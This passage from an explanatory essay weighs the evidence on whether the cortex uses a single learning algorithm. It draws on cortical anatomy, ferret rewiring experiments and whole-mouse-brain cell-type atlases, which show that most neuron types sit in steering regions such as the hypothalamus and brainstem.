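- Neurons in layer 6 send their axons to the thalamus.

Within a patch of cortex, signals flow mostly in one direction. Layer 4 excites neurons of the first class in other layers, and these excite the large neurons of layer 5, with few connections running back. Inhibitory neurons are also organized in a regular way. Researchers have found the same pattern in every area they have examined closely.

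Harris and Shepherd compare cortical areas to hands and feet, which have corresponding bones in the same arrangement but in different proportions, so that hands grasp and feet walk. Biologists call this serial homology. The comparison fits Byrnes's idea of one algorithm with local hyperparameters, but it also illustrates how much proportions can matter, since somebody who had studied only feet would understand the bones of a hand but might never guess that a hand can thread a needle.

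Running, for example, has opposite effects on a mouse's responses to sights and sounds. It excites inhibitory neurons called Vip cells in both the visual and the auditory cortex. Vip cells mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons, so their activity should make excitatory neurons more active. In the visual cortex it does, and responses to sights get stronger. In the auditory cortex, the Vip cells also inhibit the other inhibitory neurons, yet responses to sounds get weaker. Harris and Shepherd point out that an electronic circuit with a single layout can amplify or weaken a signal, depending on the values of its components. Differences in the strength of particular connections could have the same effect in the cortex.

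By Byrnes's standard, this is still one algorithm with two settings. But a researcher who predicted running's effect on hearing from an understanding of the visual cortex would have got the direction of the effect wrong. When the settings determine whether a signal goes up or down, understanding the shared circuit may leave more work to do than "well on the way" suggests.

Layer 4, where most sensory input arrives, varies more. In cats, neurons in layer 4 of the visual cortex already respond to lines of a particular orientation, because each one combines inputs from a row of points in the visual field. In tree shrews, this selectivity appears only at the next stage, in layers 2 and 3. In the touch and hearing areas of rodents, the responses of layer 4 neurons depend instead on the timing of their input. Input from the thalamus excites a neuron and, after a slight delay, inhibits it, so the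 neuron can fire only during that delay.

Harris and Shepherd found little evidence of major differences in local wiring outside layer 4. This gives the anatomical claim some support, though they also list many connections that nobody had yet tested outside a few areas. The areas that matter most to human intelligence, such as those for language and planning, are among the least studied at this level.

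Neurons of the same broad class can also differ in size and shape. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, the pyramidal neurons in layer 3 of macaques and marmosets have small, simple dendrites in the primary visual cortex. In each later visual area towards the front of the brain, the dendrites are larger and more branched, and their spines (the small bumps where most excitatory synapses form) are more densely packed. A neuron with more spines can combine more inputs. If dendrites carry out computations of their own, as Marblestone and colleagues suggested, these differences could also affect what a neuron computes from its inputs.

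### Cell types across the cortex

Researchers can compare all areas of the cortex at once by measuring gene expression. In *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2024), from Zador's laboratory and others, measured the expression of 104 genes in slices of mouse brain, leaving the cells in place. They mapped 10.3 million cells, including 4.2 million cortical neurons.

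Most areas share the same nine broad types of excitatory neuron. When the researchers divided these into finer types, a typical fine type occurred in 6 to 12 of the 37 areas they compared, and none occurred in only one area. Areas differ in their mixture of types. Using only the mixture in a small block of cortex, a computer could identify the block's area 69 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent when the researchers shuffled the data. Areas with similar mixtures also tend to be strongly connected to one another.

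Humans show a similar pattern. In 2023, Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad cell types in all of them, but the proportions of the excitatory types varied substantially. The primary visual cortex again stood out, with an expanded layer 4 and some specialised inhibitory neurons.

Differences of this kind need not take up much of the genome. The mouse cortex has about 70 fine types of excitatory neuron in Chen and colleagues' classification. A table giving the proportion of each type in each of 37 areas would have 2,590 entries, or about 10 kilobytes at 32 bits each. That leaves out the instructions for making the types and putting them in their places, but most of those can be common to all areas. The table is a good example of what Byrnes means by hyperparameters, and it is small compared with 83 megabytes of constrained DNA.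 (Whole-brain atlases make the same comparison between the cortex and other regions.)

However, cell types in such studies are groups of neurons that express similar genes. An area's mix of types shows which kinds of neurons it contains, but does not directly show the learning rule that changes their connections.

### Genes, inputs and the identity of an area

An area could get its particular mixture from the genome or from the signals that reach it. In 1988, the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed that the progenitor cells of the embryonic cortex already form a "protomap", a rough plan of the future areas, and that their descendants carry this plan as they move outwards. Supporters of the rival "protocortex" hypothesis held that the young cortex is much the same all over, and that axons from the thalamus turn its parts into different areas. *Bilateral enucleation alters gene expression and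 intraneocortical connections in the mouse* notes that data support both hypotheses.

Harris and Shepherd combine the two ideas. Several genes that control other genes are active in gradients across the developing cortex. Together they give each place a rough identity, steer its long-range axons and attract particular inputs from the thalamus. Those inputs then shape layer 4. In the touch cortex of a mouse, for instance, each whisker has its own cluster of neurons, called a barrel. Barrels don't form without input from the thalamus, and if a mouse has an abnormal number of whiskers, the pattern of barrels changes to match.

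Chen and colleagues removed both eyes from four mice the day after birth and compared their brains four weeks later with those of four littermates that had kept theirs. The eyeless mice had the same cell types as their littermates but in different proportions, especially in the primary visual cortex, where 16 fine-grained types became more or less common. The proportions in the visual areas became more like those in neighbouring areas, but the visual areas were still as easy to tell from other areas as they were in normal mice.

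*Tissueformer*, a later analysis of the same data, used a program trained on the four normal brains to recognise cortical areas. In its map of the brains of the eyeless mice, the primary visual cortex measured 7.1 square millimetres instead of 9.0. The two analyses may describe the same change. Chen and colleagues found that the mixture had shifted across the whole area, not just at its edges, and a program that must give every block a single label will assign some of the altered blocks to a neighbouring area. But edges can also move, and *The effects of lifelong blindness on murine neuroanatomy and gene expression* reports that, in 18-month-old mice without eyes from birth, connections of the touch cortex had spread into tissue that normally belongs to the visual cortex.

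The experiment probably underestimates the effect of inputs, because the mice kept their eyes until after birth and the thalamus, still connected to the cortex, could send it spontaneous activity. It still shows that a visual area can become recognisably different from its neighbours without sight.

The cortex could have a protomap and still use one learning algorithm throughout, although critics sometimes present the protomap as a refutation of cortical uniformity. The protomap is a problem for the idea that the young cortex is identical everywhere, which a uniform algorithm doesn't require. The genome could mark out areas in advance to give each its own inputs, learning speed and sensitive period, all of which Byrnes allows for. The protomap would count against a common algorithm only if it also gave areas different ways of learning, and we can't tell from gene gradients whether it does.

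### Light in the auditory cortex

Rerouting sensory signals comes closer to testing the algorithm itself. If the cortex runs one algorithm everywhere, an auditory area that receives signals from the eyes should learn to process them as the visual cortex does.

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues did this in ferrets, which are born at an early stage of brain development. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery. The researchers damaged the superior colliculus, one of the normal targets of axons from the eye, and cut the pathway that carries sound to the auditory part of the thalamus. Some axons from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals to the auditory cortex.

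In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines of particular orientations and formed a map like the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly. The sideways connections within the area had also come to resemble those of the visual cortex, although nobody had operated on the cortex itself. In *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) also found changes in the fibres that link the two hemispheres.

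Whether the ferrets could use this map was a separate question, and von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested it by rewiring only one hemisphere. The logic, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains it, goes like this:

1. The ferret learns to go left when it sees a light on the normal side and right when it hears a sound.
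2. The researchers then show it a light that only the rewired hemisphere can detect.
3. If the signal seems like a sound to the ferret, it should go right. If it seems like a light, it should go left.

The ferrets went left. Destroying the normal visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made little difference, but when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to the light. They had therefore been using the auditory cortex to detect the light. The ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

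Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but doubt that the auditory cortex acquired a new ability. Telling a light from a sound only requires detecting a signal, which an auditory area does anyway. The test with stripes required a little more than detection, but no behavioural test required the animals to use the orientation map. They also point out that the visual and auditory areas are alike to begin with. Both receive input from the thalamus in layer 4, amplify it through local excitation and sharpen it through inhibition. Von Melchner and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, that primary sensory areas perform similar operations whichever sense they serve.

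That conclusion itself implies a form of uniformity, but only among primary sensory areas. Makin and Krakauer note that nobody knows what would happen if visual input went to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which has a different structure. A successful experiment there would be much stronger evidence for a single algorithm.

The ferret experiments also don't establish whether the auditory cortex *learned* to detect orientation. In normal ferrets, some preference for orientation develops in the visual cortex even when researchers silence its spontaneous activity. If the auditory cortex has similar innate wiring, visual input might produce orientation preferences there with little learning. That would support a common developmental programme without showing that the two areas share a learning rule.

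### Blindness and early brain damage

Blindness from birth deprives the visual cortex of its usual input without any surgery. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that the primary visual cortex became active when people who had been blind from an early age read Braille. The following year, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in the visual cortex. The pulses caused blind readers to make more mistakes but did not have this effect on sighted people feeling raised letters, so the activity was contributing to the blind readers' performance.

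These results suggest that the visual cortex can help with touch and reading, as we would expect if the cortex used a general-purpose algorithm. They show less clearly whether it performs a new kind of computation. Makin and Krakauer argue that in blindness, as in some other cases, the brain makes more use of abilities an area already has. The visual cortex of sighted people receives signals from many other areas, and blindness might strengthen existing connections. It may also matter that reading Braille, like vision, depends on recognising shapes.

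Early strokes test a stronger version of uniformity. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes the cortex as a learning machine with equal potential to be trained to drive a car or to generate language. Language normally depends more on the left hemisphere. If any part of the cortex could take it over, an infant who loses the left language areas to a stroke might develop language in nearby healthy tissue. Brain scans instead show it in the corresponding areas of the right hemisphere. Makin and Krakauer describe a person born without a left temporal lobe whose language activity is entirely in the matching regions on the right, which are also active during language tasks in most people.

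The infants whose full recovery Byrnes cites are exceptions. Makin and Krakauer report that most people who have a stroke around birth end up with lifelong disabilities. Some of these disabilities come from damage to the fibres beneath the cortex, which no learning algorithm could make up for.

Byrnes can explain why language moves to the matching areas. Those areas have the right long-range connections, for instance to hearing and to the muscles of the mouth, and the same algorithm elsewhere would lack the data. This is a reasonable defence of the common algorithm, but it requires giving up "equal potential", because an area's inherited connections limit what it can learn. The architecture therefore has to count as a substantial part of what the genome specifies.

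### The passage from three layers to six

Byrnes has a different argument for a common algorithm, based on parts of the cortex that look less alike. The hippocampus and some areas that process smell have about three layers, while most of the human cortex has six. Other areas are intermediate. *The Structural Model* (García Cabezas, 2019) describes a series from areas that lack layer 4, through areas where it is poorly developed, to fully layered cortex.

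Byrnes argues that two unrelated algorithms would not have such a series between them. He gives the example of a program that sorts lists and a SAT solver, which looks for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. You can't change one into the other in small steps and have a useful program at every step. A residual network, a type of artificial network, does allow gradual change because each block of neurons adds a correction to a signal that also passes straight through. An engineer can shrink the blocks gradually until they vanish, and the network can still learn at every stage. Byrnes thinks three-layered and six-layered cortex are related in this way.

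The argument makes it less likely that the two kinds of cortex are entirely separate designs. But some different algorithms have useful intermediates, especially if they do the same job. One spam filter might add up scores for words, while another finds the most similar messages in its archive and copies their labels. A program that averages their outputs works with any weighting, even though the two filters use different algorithms. Sorting and logic have no useful intermediates because they are different jobs. Three-layered and six-layered cortex could do related jobs by different methods, with intermediate areas using some of each.

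Evolution also produces smooth series between structures that do different things. Two of the bones in the mammalian middle ear evolved from jaw bones, and fossils show intermediate animals in which the same bones served both hearing and the jaw. García Cabezas refers to a hypothesis that the six-layered cortex evolved from two older regions, one near the hippocampus and one near the areas for smell. If so, common ancestry would explain the gradation whether or not the algorithm stayed the same.

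The gradation is smoother at some scales than at others. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* compares it to a staircase, which has an overall slope even though it consists of steps. In primates, the border between the primary visual cortex and its neighbour is visible in stained tissue at low magnification. An algorithm could likewise change abruptly at a border even if the region's overall structure changes gradually.

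Even if Byrnes is right about the residual network, a network with every block removed is less capable than the full one, because it can learn only what its few remaining layers can represent. Three-layered cortex could similarly run a reduced version of the six-layered algorithm that lacks the part that makes it powerful. Researchers who understood the hippocampus would then still have to find the harder part.

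A better test would compare how synapses change during the same kind of learning in three-layered, intermediate and six-layered areas. If one formula with a few adjustable numbers described the changes in all three, that would be direct evidence for Byrnes's interpretation.

### The bird pallium

Birds can show whether similar abilities need similar tissue. The pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, has no six-layered sheet, and many of its neurons form clusters instead. Yet some crows make tools and solve problems that most mammals cannot.

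Birds do have some of the same components. Harris and Shepherd say birds and turtles have cells whose gene expression resembles that of layer 4 neurons. In 2025, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. They found that neurons with equivalent places in the circuit are born at different times and in different regions of the embryonic brain. They concluded that birds and mammals arrived at similar circuits for advanced sensory processing largely independently.

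If the circuits in birds and mammals also run the same algorithm, then two kinds of tissue that develop differently can perform the same computation. Six layers and Mountcastle's columns would be only one way to implement it, and a researcher looking for the algorithm would do better to compare connections between classes of cell. But a crow's abilities don't prove that the algorithm is the same, because different algorithms can solve the same problems.

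The findings in birds and running mice weaken step 3's link between anatomy and algorithm in different ways. In the mice, the visual and auditory cortex share a circuit layout but respond oppositely to running. Uniform tissue still favours a common algorithm, because we would expect it if the cortex used one algorithm with different settings, whereas it would be a surprising coincidence if the cortex used 50,000 unrelated algorithms. The evidence is strongest for the primary sensory areas and much weaker for the areas involved in language and planning.

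## What the cell atlases counted

Step 5 is the factual claim that most of the brain's cell types are below the cortex. In December 2023, three teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, and all three found the largest numbers of types in the hypothalamus, the midbrain and the hindbrain (in these counts, the pons and medulla, which together with the midbrain form the brainstem). Neuroscientists used to expect the opposite. Chen and Macosko recount in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that in 2004 Richard Masland, an expert on the retina, estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types.

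### From tissue to a list of types

When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of that gene, so a sample of its RNA shows which genes it is using. An atlas groups cells with similar RNA and records where in the brain each group lies. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, did this in five steps:

1. They cut samples from 92 places in the frozen brains of 55 mice, broke the cells open and collected the nuclei, which contain some of each cell's RNA.
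2. They attached a different chemical barcode to the RNA of each nucleus. A sequencing machine could then read all the RNA together, and a computer could work out which nucleus it came from.
3. For every nucleus, the computer found the 50 others with the most similar RNA.
4. It grouped nuclei that had many of these neighbours in common, and then divided each group again in the same way until no further split met the team's standard.
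5. To locate the groups, the team laid thin slices of another mouse's brain on beads 10 micrometres across, which captured the RNA at each point.

The score behind step 4 is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where *A* and *B* are the sets of neighbours of two nuclei. If two nuclei share 25 of their 50 neighbours, the score is 25/75, or one third.

These scores don't determine where one type ends and the next begins, so the team had to choose when to stop dividing groups. It kept two groups separate only if each had at least three marker genes, which are genes common in that group but found in fewer than a tenth of the cells in the other. The team also dropped any group smaller than the square root of the number of nuclei it was dividing. In the first round, which divided about 5.9 million nuclei, the cutoff was about 2,400.

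Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, worked mostly with whole cells, which they separated with an enzyme. They collected about 7 million cells from 317 mice and discarded about 3 million, many of them damaged or stuck together. To count two groups as separate, they required at least eight genes that were more or less on in one and off in the other, but a group could be as small as four cells.

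They also arranged the groups into a hierarchy, like species within genera and families. For the upper levels, they compared only 534 genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. They chose this over using all 8,460 of their marker genes because the result agreed better with what they already knew about the locations and origins of cell types. They then adjusted borderline cases by eye. The upper levels therefore partly reflect earlier ideas about brain anatomy.

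Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) made the third atlas, *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, by imaging the RNA of more than 1,100 genes in about 10 million cells, in slices from four brains. They gave each cell the label of the type it most resembled in Yao and colleagues' list, so the atlas is good evidence about where those types are, but it doesn't provide an independent count of them.

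### The number of types in each region

Yao and colleagues found 5,322 types at the finest level, which they call clusters. These belong to 1,201 supertypes, 338 subclasses and 34 classes. Neurons account for 5,205 of the clusters, and the rest include supporting cells and blood vessel cells. Langlieb and colleagues found 4,998 clusters in 4,388,420 nuclei, and 97 percent of the clusters were neurons. The similar totals are probably partly a coincidence, because the two rules differ so much.

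The table shows how Yao and colleagues' neurons divide up. "Cortex" has Byrnes's broad sense here, which includes the hippocampus.

| Group of neurons | Classes | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, excitatory | 4 | 38 | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum, septum and pallidum, inhibitory | 7 | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 6 | 73 | 1,404 |
| Thalamus and habenula, excitatory | 2 | 10 | 148 |
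| Midbrain and hindbrain, excitatory, serotonin and dopamine | 6 | 84 | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 4 | 75 | 1,040 |
| All neurons | 29 | 315 | 5,205 |

The rows add up to more than the totals because one class of inhibitory neurons appears in both the second and third rows. The excitatory neurons of the cerebellum appear only in the last row. If the shared class is counted once, with the hypothalamus, the third, fifth and sixth rows have 3,875 clusters, while the cortex, striatum, septum, pallidum and excitatory cerebellum have 1,182. The regions below the cortex that Byrnes, and Chen and Macosko, mostly assign to the steering subsystem therefore have about 3.3 times as many clusters as the other group.

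Langlieb and colleagues ranked the regions differently, by counting how many types it takes to account for 95 percent of the beads in each small structure. The midbrain came first, followed by the hypothalamus, the pons and the medulla. They could place only 1,937 of their 4,998 clusters in the tissue, so the ranking depends on about two fifths of the types. Still, the same regions ranked highest even though they used different mice, nuclei instead of whole cells, and a different algorithm, and that agreement is the best evidence for step 5.

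### Finer and coarser groups

The number of cell types depends on the rule used to separate them. A stricter rule merges clusters and so gives a lower count, which means the figure of 5,322 shouldn't be relied on much. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true types. When they tested how reliably a computer could put cells back into their original groups, the typical accuracy was 98 percent for subclasses but 87 percent for clusters.

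The contrast depends on how finely the cells are classified. With the regions divided as before, the ratio is nearly the same for clusters (3,875 to 1,182) and subclasses (232 to 73), but for classes it is only 16 to 11. One of those 16 classes is the cerebellum's inhibitory neurons, which Byrnes would count as part of the learning subsystem, and moving it makes the ratio 15 to 12. The two parts of the brain are therefore about equally varied at the broadest level, and the difference comes from how many smaller groups each class contains.

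Yao and colleagues relaxed their rule for some hindbrain neurons because a few clusters there were visibly mixed. They lowered the required score from 150 to 80, which roughly halved the number of genes needed to separate two groups, and did the same for one class of supporting cells. The list grew from 5,200 to 5,291 clusters at this stage, and extra samples of nuclei added another 31. These additions are far too few to explain a lead of nearly 2,700.

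A more serious problem is that neurons in the cortex often change gradually from place to place. Both teams looked for genes that are on in one group and off in another. If a gene's activity rises smoothly from the back of the cortex to the front, cells at the two ends may differ a lot, but there is no gap at which to divide them, so the teams count them as one type. Counts of discrete types therefore leave out some of the variation in the cortex.

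Graded variation makes the size of the contrast uncertain, but a rough calculation suggests that it does not reverse the direction. The study of the mouse cortex from Zador's laboratory found about 70 fine types of excitatory neuron, with a typical type occurring in 6 to 12 areas. Counting each type separately in every area where it occurs would give between 420 and 840 types. The regions in the learning subsystem would need almost 2,700 more types to match the regions they are compared with. Dividing the gradients more finely could produce that many, but the hypothalamus would have to be divided in the same way, since Yao and colleagues also describe a gradual change from front to back there.

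### Many similar types or a few very different ones

Counting cell types also ignores how much the types differ from one another. A kennel with thirty breeds of dog has more types of animal than a farm with a horse, a hen and a trout, but the farm's animals differ much more.

Yao and colleagues measured this by counting the genes whose activity differs between each pair of neuron types within a region. The hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have many types, which differ in the activity of relatively few genes. The cortex, thalamus and cerebellum have fewer types, which differ in more genes. The striatum and pallidum are in between.

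Chen and Macosko describe the same steering regions as containing "highly discrete, bespoke cell types". This gives a different impression from Yao and colleagues' finding but is compatible with it, because two types can be sharply separate and still closely related if eight genes distinguish them and thousands do not. The atlases support step 5 if it is about the number of types, but not if it is about the total amount of difference between them, for which the ranking might even be reversed. The seven-step argument relies on the number of types as a measure of inherited detail, but a long list of small variations may require less specification than its length suggests.

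The result also depends on the size of the units compared. Yao and colleagues found more clusters in a single cortical area than in many nuclei (compact groups of neurons) of the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. But most types in a cortical area recur in other areas, whereas a nucleus may have only a few types and share hardly any with its neighbours. For step 5, the whole region is the right unit, because a type has to be specified only once, however many areas use it.

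At a still smaller scale, the order of the regions changes back. Zhang and colleagues counted the subclasses of neuron among each cell's 50 nearest neighbours and found the most in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. Different kinds of neuron therefore sit side by side in these regions, which are not just collections of small, uniform compartments.

### Missing cells and passing states

The brainstem's lead in cell types does not seem to be an artefact of heavier sampling. Sampling more cells tends to reveal more rare types, but Yao and colleagues profiled far more cells from the cortex, which is 4 to 15 times as large as the other major regions, and found only an intermediate number of clusters there. Across regions, the number of clusters did not follow the number of cells profiled, even after they allowed for volume.

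The known gaps in the atlases are mostly in the steering regions. Large neurons tend to break when researchers pull tissue apart, and Yao and colleagues think they may have missed some in the midbrain and hindbrain. Langlieb and colleagues estimate that they found about 90 percent of the types their method could detect. Their rule against small groups would also affect the steering regions most, if Chen and Macosko are right that most of the types there are extremely rare. Better sampling would therefore probably increase the difference in the number of cell types between the steering regions and the cortex.

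Some clusters might also be temporary states of a single cell type. A hungry mouse's hypothalamus uses different genes from a well-fed one's, so an analysis based only on RNA could count one kind of cell as two. Langlieb and colleagues say that finding out which clusters are permanent will require samples from different times of day and different circumstances.

Yao and colleagues made one such test by collecting 1.1 million cells from mice in the dark phase of their daily cycle. The activity of the genes that run the body's clock changed throughout the brain, but no cluster consisted only of cells from the dark phase. Sex also made little difference to the total, since only 26 of the 5,322 clusters came mainly from one sex. Most of those 26 were where one would expect them, including the hypothalamus and parts of the amygdala and pallidum. Hunger, stress and social rank could still have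 produced spurious types, but they would have to account for most of the clusters in the steering regions to change the ranking.

### Septum, amygdala and thalamus

Three regions are awkward to place in either subsystem.

The inhibitory neurons of the lateral septum, a structure near the midline of the forebrain, are distinctive enough to form their own class. Yao and colleagues group them with those of the striatum and cortex. Byrnes treats the septum as an extension of the striatum, and Chen and Macosko mention its outputs as part of the learning subsystem's circuitry when they discuss addiction. However, nobody in this dispute has shown by experiment that the septum learns from scratch, and we cannot infer that from its cell types.

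The amygdala spans the learning and steering subsystems. The excitatory neurons in its cortex-like part belong with those of the cortex. Another part resembles the striatum anatomically, but many of its neurons are most like those at the front of the hypothalamus. These neurons form the class that appears in two rows of the table. Moving that class from the steering subsystem to the learning subsystem lowers the ratio of clusters from 3.3:1 to about 2.2:1. Chen and Macosko count the pallidum as steering, but many of its neurons are in the learning total above, and moving them to steering would raise the ratio.

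The hypothalamus has nearly all the diversity of the "interbrain" (the hypothalamus and thalamus together), which Chen and Macosko name as one of the most diverse parts of the brain. The thalamus and the neighbouring habenula have only 148 clusters of excitatory neurons. The thalamus also has some inhibitory neurons, but Yao and colleagues class several kinds of them with those of the hypothalamus or midbrain.

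The thalamus, like the cortex, has a small number of very distinct cell types, yet Byrnes no longer counts it among the parts that learn from scratch. A region can evidently have few cell types without learning from scratch, perhaps because it does one fairly uniform job many times over. Chen and Macosko's lists of the two subsystems leave the thalamus out. It has too few clusters to affect the overall ratio, but it is an exception to the rule they draw from the counts.

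### The two slopes

That rule is about how the number of types grows with the number of neurons. Chen and Macosko, who were also among the authors of Langlieb and colleagues' atlas, compare the number of cell types in each region of the mouse brain with its number of neurons. They take the neuron numbers from a separate source, the Blue Brain Cell Atlas. They propose that each subsystem follows a power law,

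T = a × Nᵇ, or equivalently log T = log a + b log N,

where *T* is the number of types, *N* is the number of neurons, and *a* and *b* are constants. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope *b*. If *b* is 0, a region with ten times as many neurons has the same number of types. If *b* is 0.7, it has about five times as many types, and if *b* is 1, it has ten times as many.

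*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* reports a much lower exponent *b* for the learning subsystem than for the steering subsystem. The main text describes the first relationship as "sublinear" and the second as "superlinear", which means that *b* is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. But the text gives no value for either exponent and does not describe the fitting method. According to the graph's caption, one exponent is much higher than the other. This is a weaker claim, because it would hold even if both relationships were sublinear, with exponents of 0.1 and 0.7, for example.

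A superlinear slope (*b* above 1) would be surprising, because the average number of neurons per type, *N*/*T*, would fall as regions got larger. Bigger parts of the brainstem would have to divide their neurons into smaller groups, and nothing in the atlases requires this. If two nuclei of equal size have no types in common, together they have twice the neurons and twice the types of either one, which gives a slope of exactly 1. If they share some types, the slope is lower. Two cortical areas with identical types give a slope of 0.

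Much of the difference between the slopes may therefore reflect the atlases' earlier finding that neighbouring parts of the cortex share cell types while neighbouring brainstem nuclei mostly don't. Langlieb and colleagues traced 60 percent of their mapped types to three or fewer small structures each. That would make a slope near 1 unsurprising for the steering subsystem, but a slope above 1 needs separate evidence.

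The two groups of regions could also have different slopes without any real difference between the subsystems. Every region could follow the same curve, on which the number of types rises quickly with the number of neurons at first and then levels off. The learning regions include the ones with the most neurons, which would be on the flat part of the curve, while the smaller regions would be on the steep part. Separate lines through the two groups would then have different slopes. Comparing regions with the same number of neurons would avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues' count among 50 neighbours does this on a tiny scale, and its result favours a real difference.

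Chen and Macosko also already knew from the atlases which regions were diverse when they sorted them into subsystems, which could make their comparison of the slopes circular. This problem is limited because they took the division largely from Byrnes, who did not base it on cell counts, but they could still choose where to put the doubtful regions. Putting the thalamus in the steering subsystem, as Byrnes's current boundary implies, would add a region with few cell types and might flatten the steeper line.

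### One species at one moment

The slopes compare parts of a single species' brain, so they don't show which parts gained cell types as brains evolved. Chen and Macosko, however, argue that learning systems have kept similar numbers of types over evolutionary time, whereas natural selection continues to add new types to the steering subsystem, even in old regions such as the midbrain.

Yao and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse. They think the lower part of the brain, which handles feeding, reproduction and other necessities, is older and under tighter constraint, so its many cell types have changed little. The upper part, which includes the cortex, has in their view "expanded and diversified more rapidly during evolution". Both teams offer these ideas as hypotheses, based on similar counts in adult mice. To choose between the hypotheses, researchers would have to count cell types in several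 species by the same rule and match the types across species.

The same caution applies to humans, whose genome and cortex are the subject of the seven steps. Jorstad and colleagues' comparison of human cortical areas suggests that the repetition is similar in people, but it does not provide a human ratio. That requires a count that classifies cells the same way in the cortex, hypothalamus and brainstem, because figures for the hypothalamus and cortex from separate studies may differ only in how finely each team divided cells into types.

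## Whether many cell types mean complex innate drives

In the mouse atlases, the regions that mostly belong to the steering subsystem have about three times as many neuron types as the rest of the brain. Steps 4 and 6 treat this count as a measure of inherited detail, because the genome has to identify the neurons in an innate circuit by their molecules. Even if both steps are right, they apply to all innate circuits, and only some of those are drives.

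### Labels for innate wiring

Patel asked Marblestone why each reward function would need a different cell type. Marblestone answered that innate wiring needs matching proteins. This answer depends on how a growing axon finds its target. Neurons in an embryo aren't numbered, so the axon mostly has to rely on the molecules around it, such as those on the surfaces of the cells it touches. If two cells carry the same molecules and have the same surroundings, the DNA can't reliably direct the axon to one and not the other.

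Suppose a mouse should flinch when something small moves close to its skin and run when a dark shape appears overhead, and it has separate neurons to detect each. If all the detectors carry one label and all the cells that trigger movement carry another, the only possible wiring rule is that detectors connect to triggers, so either sight will cause both movements. Keeping the reflexes apart takes two labels for the detectors and two for the triggers. A hundred such reflexes could take 200 labels but far fewer genes, because eight genes that are each on or off can make 256 labels.

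The need for labels also explains why an innate circuit can't connect directly to a learned idea. Marblestone told Patel that he would feel ashamed if Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, heard him describe LeCun's theory badly. Some neurons in Marblestone's cortex presumably respond to the thought of LeCun, but they acquired that role through learning, so the genome could not have marked them for it. An embryo can connect a shame circuit only to cells whose role is fixed in advance. In Byrnes's theory, learned predictors link ideas like the thought of LeCun to innate circuits.

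Mineault wrote *Cell types: encoding the brain's BIOS*, the essay that the Lifeboat Foundation excerpted, in reply to Patel's question. (A BIOS is the small built-in program that starts a computer before its main software loads.) Mineault had tended to regard cell types as an "implementation detail", but he now finds them a useful way to think about innate behaviour and reward. He credits conversations with Marblestone, Byrnes, Zador and others, so his change of mind is not independent support for the argument.

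The retina gives some independent support. Chen and Macosko describe how researchers sorted its neurons into dozens of types and found that individual types often perform a particular computation. One type, identified by its molecules, responds to upward motion. So a molecular type can correspond closely to a function, at least where circuits are orderly and well studied.

But the cell types in an atlas are an imperfect guide to the labels that direct wiring. Position and time of birth can also direct wiring, and the main atlases describe adult mice, whereas most wiring forms earlier. A neuron may stop making a guidance molecule once its axon has arrived, so adult types could miss some differences that mattered for wiring and include others that never did.

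### The size of a connection table

A table of which cell types connect to which gives a rough idea of how much information the types might represent. It has a row for every type that sends signals and a column for every type that receives them. Each entry is a yes or a no, so with *T* types the table takes *T*² bits.

| Connections in the table | Entries | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Among 5,000 types | 25,000,000 | 3.1 megabytes |
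| Among 200 types | 40,000 | 5 kilobytes |
| Among the 3,875 mouse types mostly in steering regions | 15,000,000 | 1.9 megabytes |
| Among the other 1,182 mouse types | 1,400,000 | 175 kilobytes |
| Between those two groups of mouse types | 9,200,000 | 1.1 megabytes |

The argument is attractive because, as the first two rows show, a brain region with 25 times as many cell types needs a table 625 times as large. Both tables would fit easily into the genome, since the larger would fill less than 4 percent of the constrained DNA.

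The contrast is much smaller with the atlas counts, which make the steering regions' table about 11 times the size of the other one. More than a third of all the entries are for connections between the two groups, such as those from midbrain dopamine neurons to the striatum. These entries belong to neither subsystem alone, so the result depends on how one divides them.

The calculation also makes three assumptions that are each unlikely to be exactly true: that the cell types are the labels, that no shorter description of the table exists, and that the genome specifies nothing about a connection's strength, timing or plasticity.

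Compression would reduce the difference. If each of the 5,000 types connected to only 50 others, listing those partners at 13 bits per partner would take about 400 kilobytes. That is still about 80 times the size of the table for 200 types, down from 625 times.

The contrast could disappear if the learning subsystem needed more detail per connection than the steering subsystem. The table for 200 types would match the one for 5,000 if each of its entries took 625 bits instead of one. That is about 78 characters, or one line of computer code, a plausible length for a rule about how a connection changes with experience. With the atlas counts, 11 bits per entry would be enough. Steering circuits need extra detail too, since the muscles used for swallowing have to contract in the right order. But nobody knows how many bits a connection takes in either subsystem, and the comparison depends on this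 as much as on the number of types.

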